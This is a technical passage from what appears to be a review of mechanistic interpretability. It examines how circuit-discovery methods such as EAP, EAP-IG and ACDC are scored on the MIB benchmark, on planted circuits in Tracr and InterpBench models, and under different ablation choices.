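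Some methods choose whole components or single dimensions of a component's output vector (which the MIB paper calls neurons) instead of edges. To put them on the same axis, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Keeping a whole component counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping a tenth of its neurons counts as keeping a tenth of each edge.

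Counting this way makes circuits built from whole components larger, and early components add far more than late ones. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer sends output to 396 inputs of later heads, 12 MLP blocks and the final output. It therefore counts as 409 edges, or 1.3% of the model, which is too large for any of the four smallest circuits. A head in the last layer counts as 2 edges. Mueller and colleagues describe the size measure as useful mainly for relative comparisons. Even relative comparisons need care when one method selects edges and the other selects components.

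The two scores also usually come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues add the edges with the highest scores first, so harmful edges come last. For CMD, they rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so a strongly harmful edge can be added early. On IOI in GPT-2, the method EAP-IG gets a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. One set of circuits could not have produced both, because if the area under a curve is 1.85, the area between that curve and the line $f = 1$ must be at least 0.85.

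### What the size axis does to the scores

The ten sizes look evenly spread because each is about double the last, but the integrals treat size on an ordinary linear scale. Under the trapezoidal rule, each measurement counts in proportion to the gap between its neighbours:

| Circuit size | Weight in CPR and CMD |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 0.02 |
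| 5% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

The last row is the full model, for which $f$ is always 1. The 20% and 50% circuits account for 80% of the remaining weight, and the five smallest circuits together account for less than 5% of it.

A hypothetical method whose circuits recover none of the model's performance until every edge is present would have a CMD of 0.749, with 0.499 coming from the stretch between 0.1% and 50% of edges and 0.25 from the slope between 50% and 100%. MIB's control, which ranks edges at random, scores between 0.68 and 0.75. An uninformative method therefore scores roughly 0.75, not 1. The close match between the calculated and published scores also shows that the published scores use a linear axis, although the figure that illustrates them in the paper has a logarithmic one.

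Suppose two methods both find perfect circuits, but at different sizes. The first has $f = 0$ at 0.1% and 0.2% of edges and $f = 1$ from 0.5% on, for a CMD of 0.0025. The second has $f = 0$ up to 2% and $f = 1$ from 5% on, for a CMD of 0.034. Their CMDs differ by only about 0.03, even though the second method needs ten times as many edges. In GPT-2 small, that means about 1,600 edges instead of the 160 that a person might manage to study.

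A third method has $f = 1$ at every size, starting with a 32-edge circuit, except that its 20% and 50% circuits are off by 0.1. These small errors, in circuits with thousands of edges that nobody would try to read, worsen its score by 0.06, enough to rank it below the method that found nothing in its first 650 edges.

CMD on a linear axis therefore mostly measures whether large circuits, a fifth to a half of the model, have the right logit difference. The circuits that interpretability researchers publish are usually much smaller. ACDC's 68-edge circuit for completing years is about 0.2% of the graph. Edge Pruning's CodeLlama circuit is under 0.04%, which is smaller than any circuit MIB tests.

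Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, make the same objection and propose a circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages over the logarithm of size:

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \min\{1, f(C_{k_j})\}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weight $w_j$ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a log scale, so each of MIB's ten sizes makes up 9% to 11% of the total weight. Values above 1 count as 1. The method that succeeds at sizes of 0.5% and above would get a CRS of 0.80, and the one that succeeds at 5% and above would get 0.50.

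The choice of score can also change which of two real curves ranks higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two rankings of heads for subject–verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while the second stays at zero until circuits reach about 1% in size and then overshoots. The second does better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and slightly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better), but the first does better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

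CRS also has a weakness, because its cap at 1 hides overshoot. A circuit with three times the model's logit difference gets the same score as one that matches the model, so the score does not help someone trying to understand how the model behaves.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a different complaint about CMD. A method that correctly identifies a strongly harmful edge will include it because of its high absolute score. This lowers $f$ and worsens CMD, even though CMD is the score meant for finding such edges. The complaint is fair, but because the size axis is linear, the effect is small as long as the problem is confined to small circuits. A curve at 0.5 instead of 1 for every size up to 2% would worsen CMD by only 0.017.

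### Which methods do best

Mueller and colleagues tested several families of methods. These were their main entries:

- **Exact edge patching** ablates every edge separately and measures the effect.
- **EAP** is Syed and colleagues' estimate of those effects.
- **EAP-IG-inputs** is Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG.
- **EAP-IG-activations** blends the two prompts' activations inside the model, one layer at a time, instead of their embeddings.
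- **NAP-IG** applies integrated gradients to neurons and not to edges.
- **Information flow routes** keeps an edge if what one component writes resembles what the next one reads, with no ablation at all.
- **Uniform gradient sampling (UGS)** trains masks on the edges.

All of them ran on three of the combinations. Each cell of the table gives CMD and then CPR on the public test prompts:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, colour questions |
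|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
| NAP-IG | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
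| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average by both scores. On CPR, it averages 1.56 over all 11 combinations, far ahead of plain EAP at 0.93. On CMD, EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.068 and plain EAP 0.075. The two are practically tied there, because an error of 0.02 at the 50% size would be enough to cancel the lead.

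Exact edge patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate what it measures. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Like EAP, it scores each edge separately, so even exact measurements can be a poor guide to the effect of removing thousands of edges at once. But UGS, which trains all its masks together, did not score highest either.

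The choice of ablation during discovery also affects the score. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with mean activations. Every test in MIB uses counterfactual ablation, so a method that also uses it during discovery has an advantage, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

The CMD results were similar on the private test set, where no score for EAP-IG-inputs changed by more than 0.01. The CPR results were less consistent, and on the hard half of ARC the score for EAP-IG-inputs fell from 0.98 on the public prompts to 0.31 on the private ones, not far above the random ranking's 0.25.

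These baselines do not include ACDC or Edge Pruning. In MIB, EAP-IG performs best among the methods in the table, but this result doesn't show how it compares with a method that re-measures the circuit after each deletion.

### The shared task and its successors

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition based on MIB in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

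One team combined existing methods, and its strongest entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team worked on how to choose edges after scoring them. It recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It then filled a fixed share of each circuit with the most helpful edges and the rest with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. It also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best selection under constraints. The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

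On IOI in GPT-2, every submission in the published results had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, and EAP-IG already had 0.03. An improvement of 0.01 is hard to interpret because it could mean that perfect circuits appear at 0.5% of the edges instead of 2%, or that the 50% circuit is 0.025 closer to the full model.

CPR left more room for improvement, and averaging the scores gave a CPR of 2.43 on the same task, compared with about 1.9 for EAP-IG. Results on other models were uneven. The path method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, and the edge-selection method had a CMD of 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Arad and colleagues found "no clear winner", because the best method depended on which score was used.

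Researchers have kept using the benchmark in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes how gradients pass through the model's non-linear parts. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a new method based on the geometry of the answer tokens has CMD and CPR comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG remains a common choice and is the recommended default in the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026).

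The most informative result of the year may be that two 2026 methods rank differently depending on the score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained their method, JuntaLearner, to find components whose removal destroys the behaviour. They compared it with MAttr, which trains by ablating everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does. Over twelve combinations of model and task (counting addition and subtraction separately), MAttr had higher CPR and CRS, but JuntaLearner did far better on CMD.

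Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the CMD result as a sum of $1 - \text{CMD}$, which was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. These sums correspond to an average CMD of 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr's average is worse than the 0.75 for a method whose circuits do nothing until they include the whole model, because its circuits overshoot. Overshoot also accounts for most of MAttr's lead on CPR. MAttr is a reasonable choice for finding a compact set of components that push towards the right answer, but not for finding circuits that behave like the model.

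### The trade-off in five Pythia models

A published circuit is usually one point that researchers chose on a curve of this kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues document this choice in detail for ACDC. They used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. It has to produce the target word next. The counterfactual prompt replaces the five repeated words with other words.

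The team ran ACDC at 11 values of its threshold $\tau$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, each about 2.5 times the previous one, and measured each circuit's size and its KL divergence from the full model. They kept a threshold only if no other gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. From the remaining circuits, they selected those that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, had a divergence below 0.5 and had a size within an expected range. A person then picked one threshold per model.

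The table gives the share of edges at the chosen threshold and at its two neighbours, along with the divergence and the accuracy kept at the chosen one:

| Model | Edges in graph | Share at next lower $\tau$ | Share at chosen $\tau$ | Share at next higher $\tau$ | KL divergence | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 44.6% | 32.9% | 22.3% | 0.24 | 85% |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 18.6% | 12.2% | 7.9% | 0.28 | 96% |
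| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.29 | 97% |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 14.2% | 9.4% | 5.5% | 0.48 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.50 | 94% |

Moving the threshold by one step changes the circuit's size by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. A statement such as "the circuit for copying in Pythia-410m has 3,444 edges" therefore depends on how much divergence the researchers accepted.

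Size comparisons between models have the same problem. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have graphs with the same number of edges. The larger model's circuit is smaller, with 2.6% of the edges compared with 4.3%, but its divergence is higher, at 0.50 compared with 0.29. The difference in size may reflect the two chosen thresholds as much as how compactly each model does the task.

Accuracy and divergence don't always change together, either. The circuits for Pythia-160m and Pythia-1.4b keep similar shares of their models' accuracy, but the Pythia-1.4b circuit diverges from its model almost twice as much. A circuit can still rank the right word first even when the probabilities of other words change.

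### EAP-IG against ACDC at the same size

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on this task and cut its circuits to the size of ACDC's. In the four larger Pythia models, the EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. To reach even half the accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC. In the larger models, those EAP-IG circuits contained 14–27% of the whole graph's edges.

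This seems hard to reconcile with EAP-IG's first place in MIB. The linear size axis is a likely reason, since it gives so little weight to the sizes at which EAP-IG failed here. Suppose a method's circuits do nothing up to 10% of the edges and match the model from 20% on, as EAP-IG's roughly do on the larger Pythia models. Its CMD would be 0.15. A method that succeeds from 5% on, as ACDC roughly does on Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b, would get 0.034. The first method fails almost completely at every size a researcher might want to read, yet its score is only 0.115 worse, on a scale where an uninformed method gets 0.75.

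Still, that gap would be easy to see in MIB, where the best two methods differ by 0.007 on average. EAP-IG can't have failed this way on IOI, because its CMD there is between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, and a curve that stayed at zero through the 5% size would add at least 0.07 to the CMD. So EAP-IG does recover much of the logit difference on IOI with a few per cent of the edges.

The score is more ambiguous on harder tasks. For Llama on the colour questions, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.14. A method whose circuits were useless up to 10% of the full model's size and perfect above that would score about the same, and so would a method that was off by 0.19 at every size below the full model. Only the second method would have found a usable small circuit.

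So the scoring hides part of the difference but does not explain it. MIB has no ACDC entry, so it never ranked EAP-IG above ACDC, which resolves much of the apparent conflict. The rest of the conflict probably comes from differences between the two experiments.

The difference in results most likely comes from how success is measured. MIB compares the logits of two answers, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count a prompt as correct only if the target beats every other token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. A circuit could recover most of the logit difference between the target and one wrong word and still have an accuracy near zero because some third word scores higher than the target.

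Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the way EAP-IG builds circuits explains their result. Taking the edges with the highest scores can leave some of them disconnected, whereas ACDC checks the whole remaining circuit each time it deletes an edge. Disconnected edges probably do hurt small EAP-IG circuits, but Mueller and colleagues also took the top-scoring edges for EAP-IG and report that only information flow routes needed a search for connected circuits. Disconnected edges alone therefore can't explain the different outcomes, unless they do more harm on the copying task or in Pythia.

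The comparison also used circuit sizes that suited ACDC. The team chose each threshold partly because ACDC's circuit stayed accurate there, then matched the EAP-IG circuit to that size. They treat the EAP-IG runs as a check on their other findings, not as a test of which method is better.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found the reverse order when it used circuits to decide which parts of a model to fine-tune. Circuits from plain EAP worked markedly better than those from ACDC or Edge Pruning. The experiment did not test whether a circuit could do the task with everything else ablated. A list of individually important components may be enough for choosing which parts to retrain, even if those components could not do the task alone.

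## Tests against a circuit planted in advance

CPR and CMD measure how a circuit behaves when the rest of the model is ablated, so they don't require knowing the right circuit beforehand. Researchers can also test a discovery method on a model whose circuit they already know, or think they know, by counting how many of the right edges it finds.

### Scoring edges against a hand-found circuit

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against circuits that other teams had worked out by hand, including the one for IOI. They treated these circuits as the correct answer, so a discovery method is a classifier that predicts whether each edge in the graph belongs to the hand-found circuit.

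Two rates measure how well the method recovers the circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Both rise as the threshold loosens. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

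Suppose a model has six edges, two of them in the circuit, and a method ranks them in the order circuit, other, circuit, other, other, other:

| Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 1/2 for the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 for the rest, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.875. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, since the circuit edge ranks higher in seven of the eight possible pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0.5 and a reversed one 0.

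A high AUROC can be misleading when the circuit is tiny. Suppose a circuit contains 68 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small's graph, and a method ranks 324 wrong edges first, followed by all 68 right ones. Each right edge outranks 99% of the wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.99, but the method's 68 top-ranked edges are all wrong.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods: Subnetwork Probing, which trains masks on whole components, and a method that ranks heads by an importance score. ACDC had the highest AUROC on IOI and on completing years. But its results depended heavily on the settings. On IOI it did worse with logit difference than with KL divergence, while on completing Python documentation it did well with that task's own measure.

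The test also depends on the hand-found circuit being right. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the list of backup heads in the IOI circuit is incomplete, and a method would lose marks for finding any backup the list omits. The test does reward finding the listed backups, though. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) credits its high AUROC partly to finding the backup and negative name movers, which other methods struggled to find.

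### Why overlap does not guarantee faithfulness

Even when the correct circuit is reliably known, a method can find most of its edges and still return a circuit that doesn't work. Suppose a task needs ten edges in a chain. A circuit with only nine of them overlaps 90% with the correct one but can't do the task, while a circuit with all ten plus ten useless edges overlaps only 50% but does the task perfectly.

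Hanna and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task depends on. Missing one edge like this can make a circuit unfaithful while barely changing the overlap.

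They then compared circuits across nine tasks, using the smallest circuit they had found for each task with at least 85% faithfulness. They measured the overlap of every pair and ran each circuit on the other's task. Overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness on the other task, at 0.86 when they counted shared components and 0.83 when they counted shared edges. Much of this is to be expected, since circuits that share almost nothing seldom work on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones do.

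In the middle of the range, overlap was a poor predictor of how well one task's circuit worked on another. The circuits for naming a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other") had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap alone cannot predict both numbers, because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it do other tasks. Two variants of the year-completion task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each one's circuit worked well on the other.

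Hanna and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness separately. They suggest that overlap with a trustworthy circuit might instead indicate completeness, and they expect a faithful and complete circuit to be "relatively unique". Whether it is unique depends on the definition of completeness. In the earlier ten-stage example, only one circuit passes Wang and colleagues' original tests, but many are faithful and pass the complement test.

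### Building the answer into the model

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues built *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know for certain which circuit the model contains. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. One program that Conmy and colleagues used computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To do this, the model can mark each x with 1 and every other token with 0, then use an attention head to average the marks up to the current position.

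On this program and one that reverses a list, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold with zero ablation, but did poorly when it resampled activations from other inputs. This is probably because some necessary edges carry the same information on every input. Reversing a list, for example, requires each token's position, and positions don't change between lists of the same length. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact, and the edges that carry it look unnecessary.

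Compiled models are also very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of their weights and activations are zero. They therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to carry out known circuits. They assign each step of the program to a component of the network and train the network with three losses. The first makes it give the right answers in ordinary runs. The other two are

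$$L_{\text{match}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(P(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\; N(b;\, \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $P(b; V \leftarrow s)$ is the program's output on input $b$ when step $V$ takes the value it would have on another input $s$. $N$ is the network, $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to step $V$, $U$ is a component with no assigned step, and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$.

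In the program that counts x's, let $b$ be the input a, x, b, x and let $s$ be the input x, x, a, a. If $V$ is the marking step, its value on $s$ is 1, 1, 0, 0. With that value substituted, the program run on $b$ outputs 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2. The matching loss trains the network to output the same numbers on $b$ when the component assigned to $V$ gets its activations from $s$.

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss, which stops components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$ and has three components, only one of which is assigned to the intended circuit. If the other two output $x$ and $-x$, they cancel, and the network passes every test of the assigned component. But replacing either of those two alone changes the answer, so the output also depends on components outside the intended circuit.

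*InterpBench* contains 85 models of compiled programs and one of a simplified IOI circuit, which keeps only three of Wang and colleagues' seven classes of heads and has no backup heads. In the 16 models that Gupta and colleagues studied in detail, components outside the circuit had little effect under resampling or mean ablation. They did have an effect under zero ablation, which removes the constant that the strictness loss allows them to contribute. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though they consider zero ablation unreliable.

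On these 16 models, ACDC and EAP-IG had the best AUROCs, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC beat Subnetwork Probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), although the two had looked about equally good on hand-found circuits. Plain EAP did poorly, despite having done well on hand-found circuits.

Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores on both kinds of intervention. The small gradients could explain why plain EAP failed. They also weaken the claim that a method that can't find the circuit in these small models won't find faithful ones in the most advanced language models, since a method might fail on *InterpBench* only because of how the models were trained.

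### The planted circuit in MIB

The fifth model in MIB is a transformer with 6 layers and 4 heads per layer, which Mueller and colleagues trained in a similar way to contain a planted IOI circuit. The table compares each method's AUROC on this model with its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 (lower CMD is better). The results are from the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Methods use counterfactual activations for ablation unless the table lists another kind. "Learned" means ablation with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

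| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP (mean) | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP (learned) | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| NAP (NAP-IG without integrated gradients) | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

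Exact edge patching has the best CMD and CPR on GPT-2, but the worst AUROC on the planted circuit, well below that of a random ranking. Across the ten real methods, the rank correlation between performance on AUROC and on CMD is about zero. Without exact patching it rises to about 0.35, which is still weak.

Exact patching probably did poorly on Qwen because it used fewer prompts and tested each edge separately. Those factors could also explain its AUROC of 0.28 here, but neither seems to have hurt it on GPT-2. The score is also too far below 0.5, which a random ranking would get, to come from a lack of information alone. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, about the same as EAP-IG-inputs, so exact patching does seem to separate many of the planted edges from the rest, but it ranks them below the others. This could happen if those edges had negative scores and the ranking took the sign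 into account.

The numbers are also noisy because they come from one small circuit. If it had ten edges, the AUROC of a random ranking would typically vary by about 0.09 around 0.5, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.81 may mean little. The two columns also describe different models, since MIB has no CMD for the planted circuit and no AUROC for GPT-2. The disagreement may therefore come from the models as much as from the scores. Still, a method's success at finding small circuits that perform well in GPT-2 is evidently poor evidence that it would find a known circuit in another model.

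### Other circuits beside the planted one

Chen and colleagues object that tests of this kind assume there is one correct circuit, which is a fair criticism of what researchers can conclude from them. The tests can show that a method has missed a circuit known to be there. But researchers deliberately trained these models to contain the circuit and penalised other components for affecting the output, so a method's success is not evidence about whether ordinary training also produces a single circuit. Even in a model with a planted circuit, a low AUROC might mean that the method found a different set of edges that works just as well.

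In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the circuits for ten *InterpBench* models. They first had to decide which edges the planted circuit contains, because *InterpBench* runs circuits as sets of components, each sending its output everywhere. In one model the planted circuit has 30 listed edges, but reproducing what its components do takes 587 edges. An edge-by-edge score could therefore depend heavily on which list is used.

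Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a method that trains masks on edges, each 30 times per model, and cut every circuit they found to the size of the planted one. They then resampled everything outside each circuit and checked how often the circuit's answers agreed with the full model's on new prompts. Some methods did poorly. In one model, plain EAP's circuits agreed with the full model only 26% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the planted circuit.

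On average, EAP-IG's circuits did better than the planted circuit in nine of the ten models and equally well in one. In seven models their average agreement was 100%. The 30 runs on each model gave 30 different circuits in nine models and 25 in one. Many circuits of the same size as the planted one can therefore be as faithful.

They may not differ much from it, however. Two circuits count as different here if they differ by a single edge, and a 587-edge version of a 30-edge circuit probably has many edges that a method could swap without consequence. When Geng and colleagues replaced half of that circuit's edges at random, its agreement fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, about the rate expected from guessing among the task's 30 possible answers. The successful circuits may well share the edges that matter. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching the model's outputs does not identify its mechanism.

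The planted circuits did not always reach full agreement either, ranging from 97.3% to 100%. The strictness loss replaces one component outside the circuit at a time, while this test resamples all of them together, so their joint effects may explain the remaining disagreement.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether a faithfulness score would rank the planted circuit above altered versions of it. They made 1,769 altered versions of the ten circuits by swapping edges while keeping the size fixed, and scored them by KL divergence. With resampling, 50 altered circuits (3%) scored better than the planted one even though their agreement with the full model on new prompts was lower, usually by about 0.1 percentage points. With zero ablation, this was true of 539 (30%), and in one model the altered circuits that outscored the planted one agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often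 on average.

The comparison is biased towards resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure agreement. But the result fits what Gupta and colleagues saw when they zeroed components outside the circuit. A planted circuit is the correct circuit for the kind of ablation used in its training, and another kind can make a worse circuit look better.

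## Re-testing published circuits: other ablations, worst-case inputs and statistical tests

Whether a planted circuit passes a test depends on the kind of ablation. In 2024, three teams examined whether this also holds for published circuits from trained models. Each team kept the circuits fixed and changed the test. Nearly all of these circuits come from very small models: GPT-2 small or toy transformers with two or four layers. Later work has extended some of the findings to models with one to eight billion parameters.

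### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that every ablation test of a circuit involves:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons |
| What to replace | a component's whole output (a node), its input to one other component (an edge), or a full path from input to output |
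| Replacement value | zero, a mean, the activation from another prompt, or the activation from a noisy input |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a run on a corrupted prompt |
| Set | the circuit or its complement |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The meaning of a good score depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. One common test damages everything outside the circuit during a normal run and checks whether the model still performs the task. Another restores the circuit's normal activations during a run on a corrupted prompt and checks whether performance recovers. The second test is easier to pass because the restored components also send their normal signal along edges outside the circuit.

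For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues varied what they replaced, the replacement value and the token positions. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular positions but tested it by replacing the whole outputs of heads. This left every connection between the circuit's heads working, including those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues replaced every edge outside the circuit, the score rose, and the circuit recovered well over 100% of the model's logit difference on the median prompt. They find this worrying because the edge test best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the scores.

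The published figure of 87% also depended on the order of names in the prompt, with the circuit consistently scoring higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Yu and colleagues report using only BABA templates, so a circuit that merely copied the second name could have matched the perfect accuracy of their DiscoGP circuit.

The score also rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, and averaging over only about four reproduces the published 87%. This is probably because a mean over a few prompts still carries information about the names in them, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

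The order of averaging and dividing also changed the scores. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 73%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 1,000%, which average to 525%. On IOI, the second method gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

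Both conventions remain in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides one average by another, while *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, averages percentages. *The Validation Gap* adds edges 20 at a time until the score falls between 99% and 101%, so the choice of convention can affect both the size and the score of its circuits.

Even with the whole method fixed, scores varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance, because researchers may have selected a high-variance circuit partly for errors that cancel out.

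An average can also hide separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for one circuit on an equal mix of arithmetic prompts and prompts about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, this mixed circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Almost all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of these single-task circuits, so its high scores are not evidence of a shared mechanism.

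The docstring circuit, which predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation, responded differently to the same changes. It comes from a four-layer model without MLP blocks. When its discoverers resampled whole heads, the circuit answered 58% of prompts correctly, compared with 56% for the full model. Resampling edges gave a much lower score, and replacing edges with their means gave a much higher one. Keeping only the token positions that the circuit specifies lowered the score sharply, the opposite of the effect on IOI. The heads therefore seem to matter at positions that the published description leaves out.

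### Why the ablation partly sets the task

Miller and colleagues see the ablation as part of what defines the circuit's task, and they do not conclude that one of these tests is right and the others are wrong. Replacing activations with means over IOI-like prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Zero ablation removes that information, which means the circuit must also work out that a name comes next. The choice of prompts for the mean also matters, because a mean over ordinary web text would carry little of this information.

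Mean ablation and resampling give different results for a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that recalls which sport an athlete plays. With everything mean-ablated, the model picks the right one of three sports about 33% of the time, which is chance. With everything resampled, it scores 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and its activations favour that sport. The circuit does far better under mean ablation but also scores 0% under resampling, where it would have to overcome evidence for a wrong answer as well as supply the right one. The circuit was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to include everything the model needs for the task, so the 0% doesn't refute the original claim.

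Compiled models allow a cleaner test because their program is known. In the Tracr model that computes the fraction of x's so far, the only useful information one edge carries is the tokens' positions. Resampling leaves these positions intact, as it does in the list-reversing program, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation.

Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in their answer key but ran their search methods with resampling. Miller and colleagues rescored the methods on this program and the list-reversing one, using a key based on resampling. They also adapted the two methods that worked on whole components to select edges instead. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly, including ACDC, which had done poorly against the old key.

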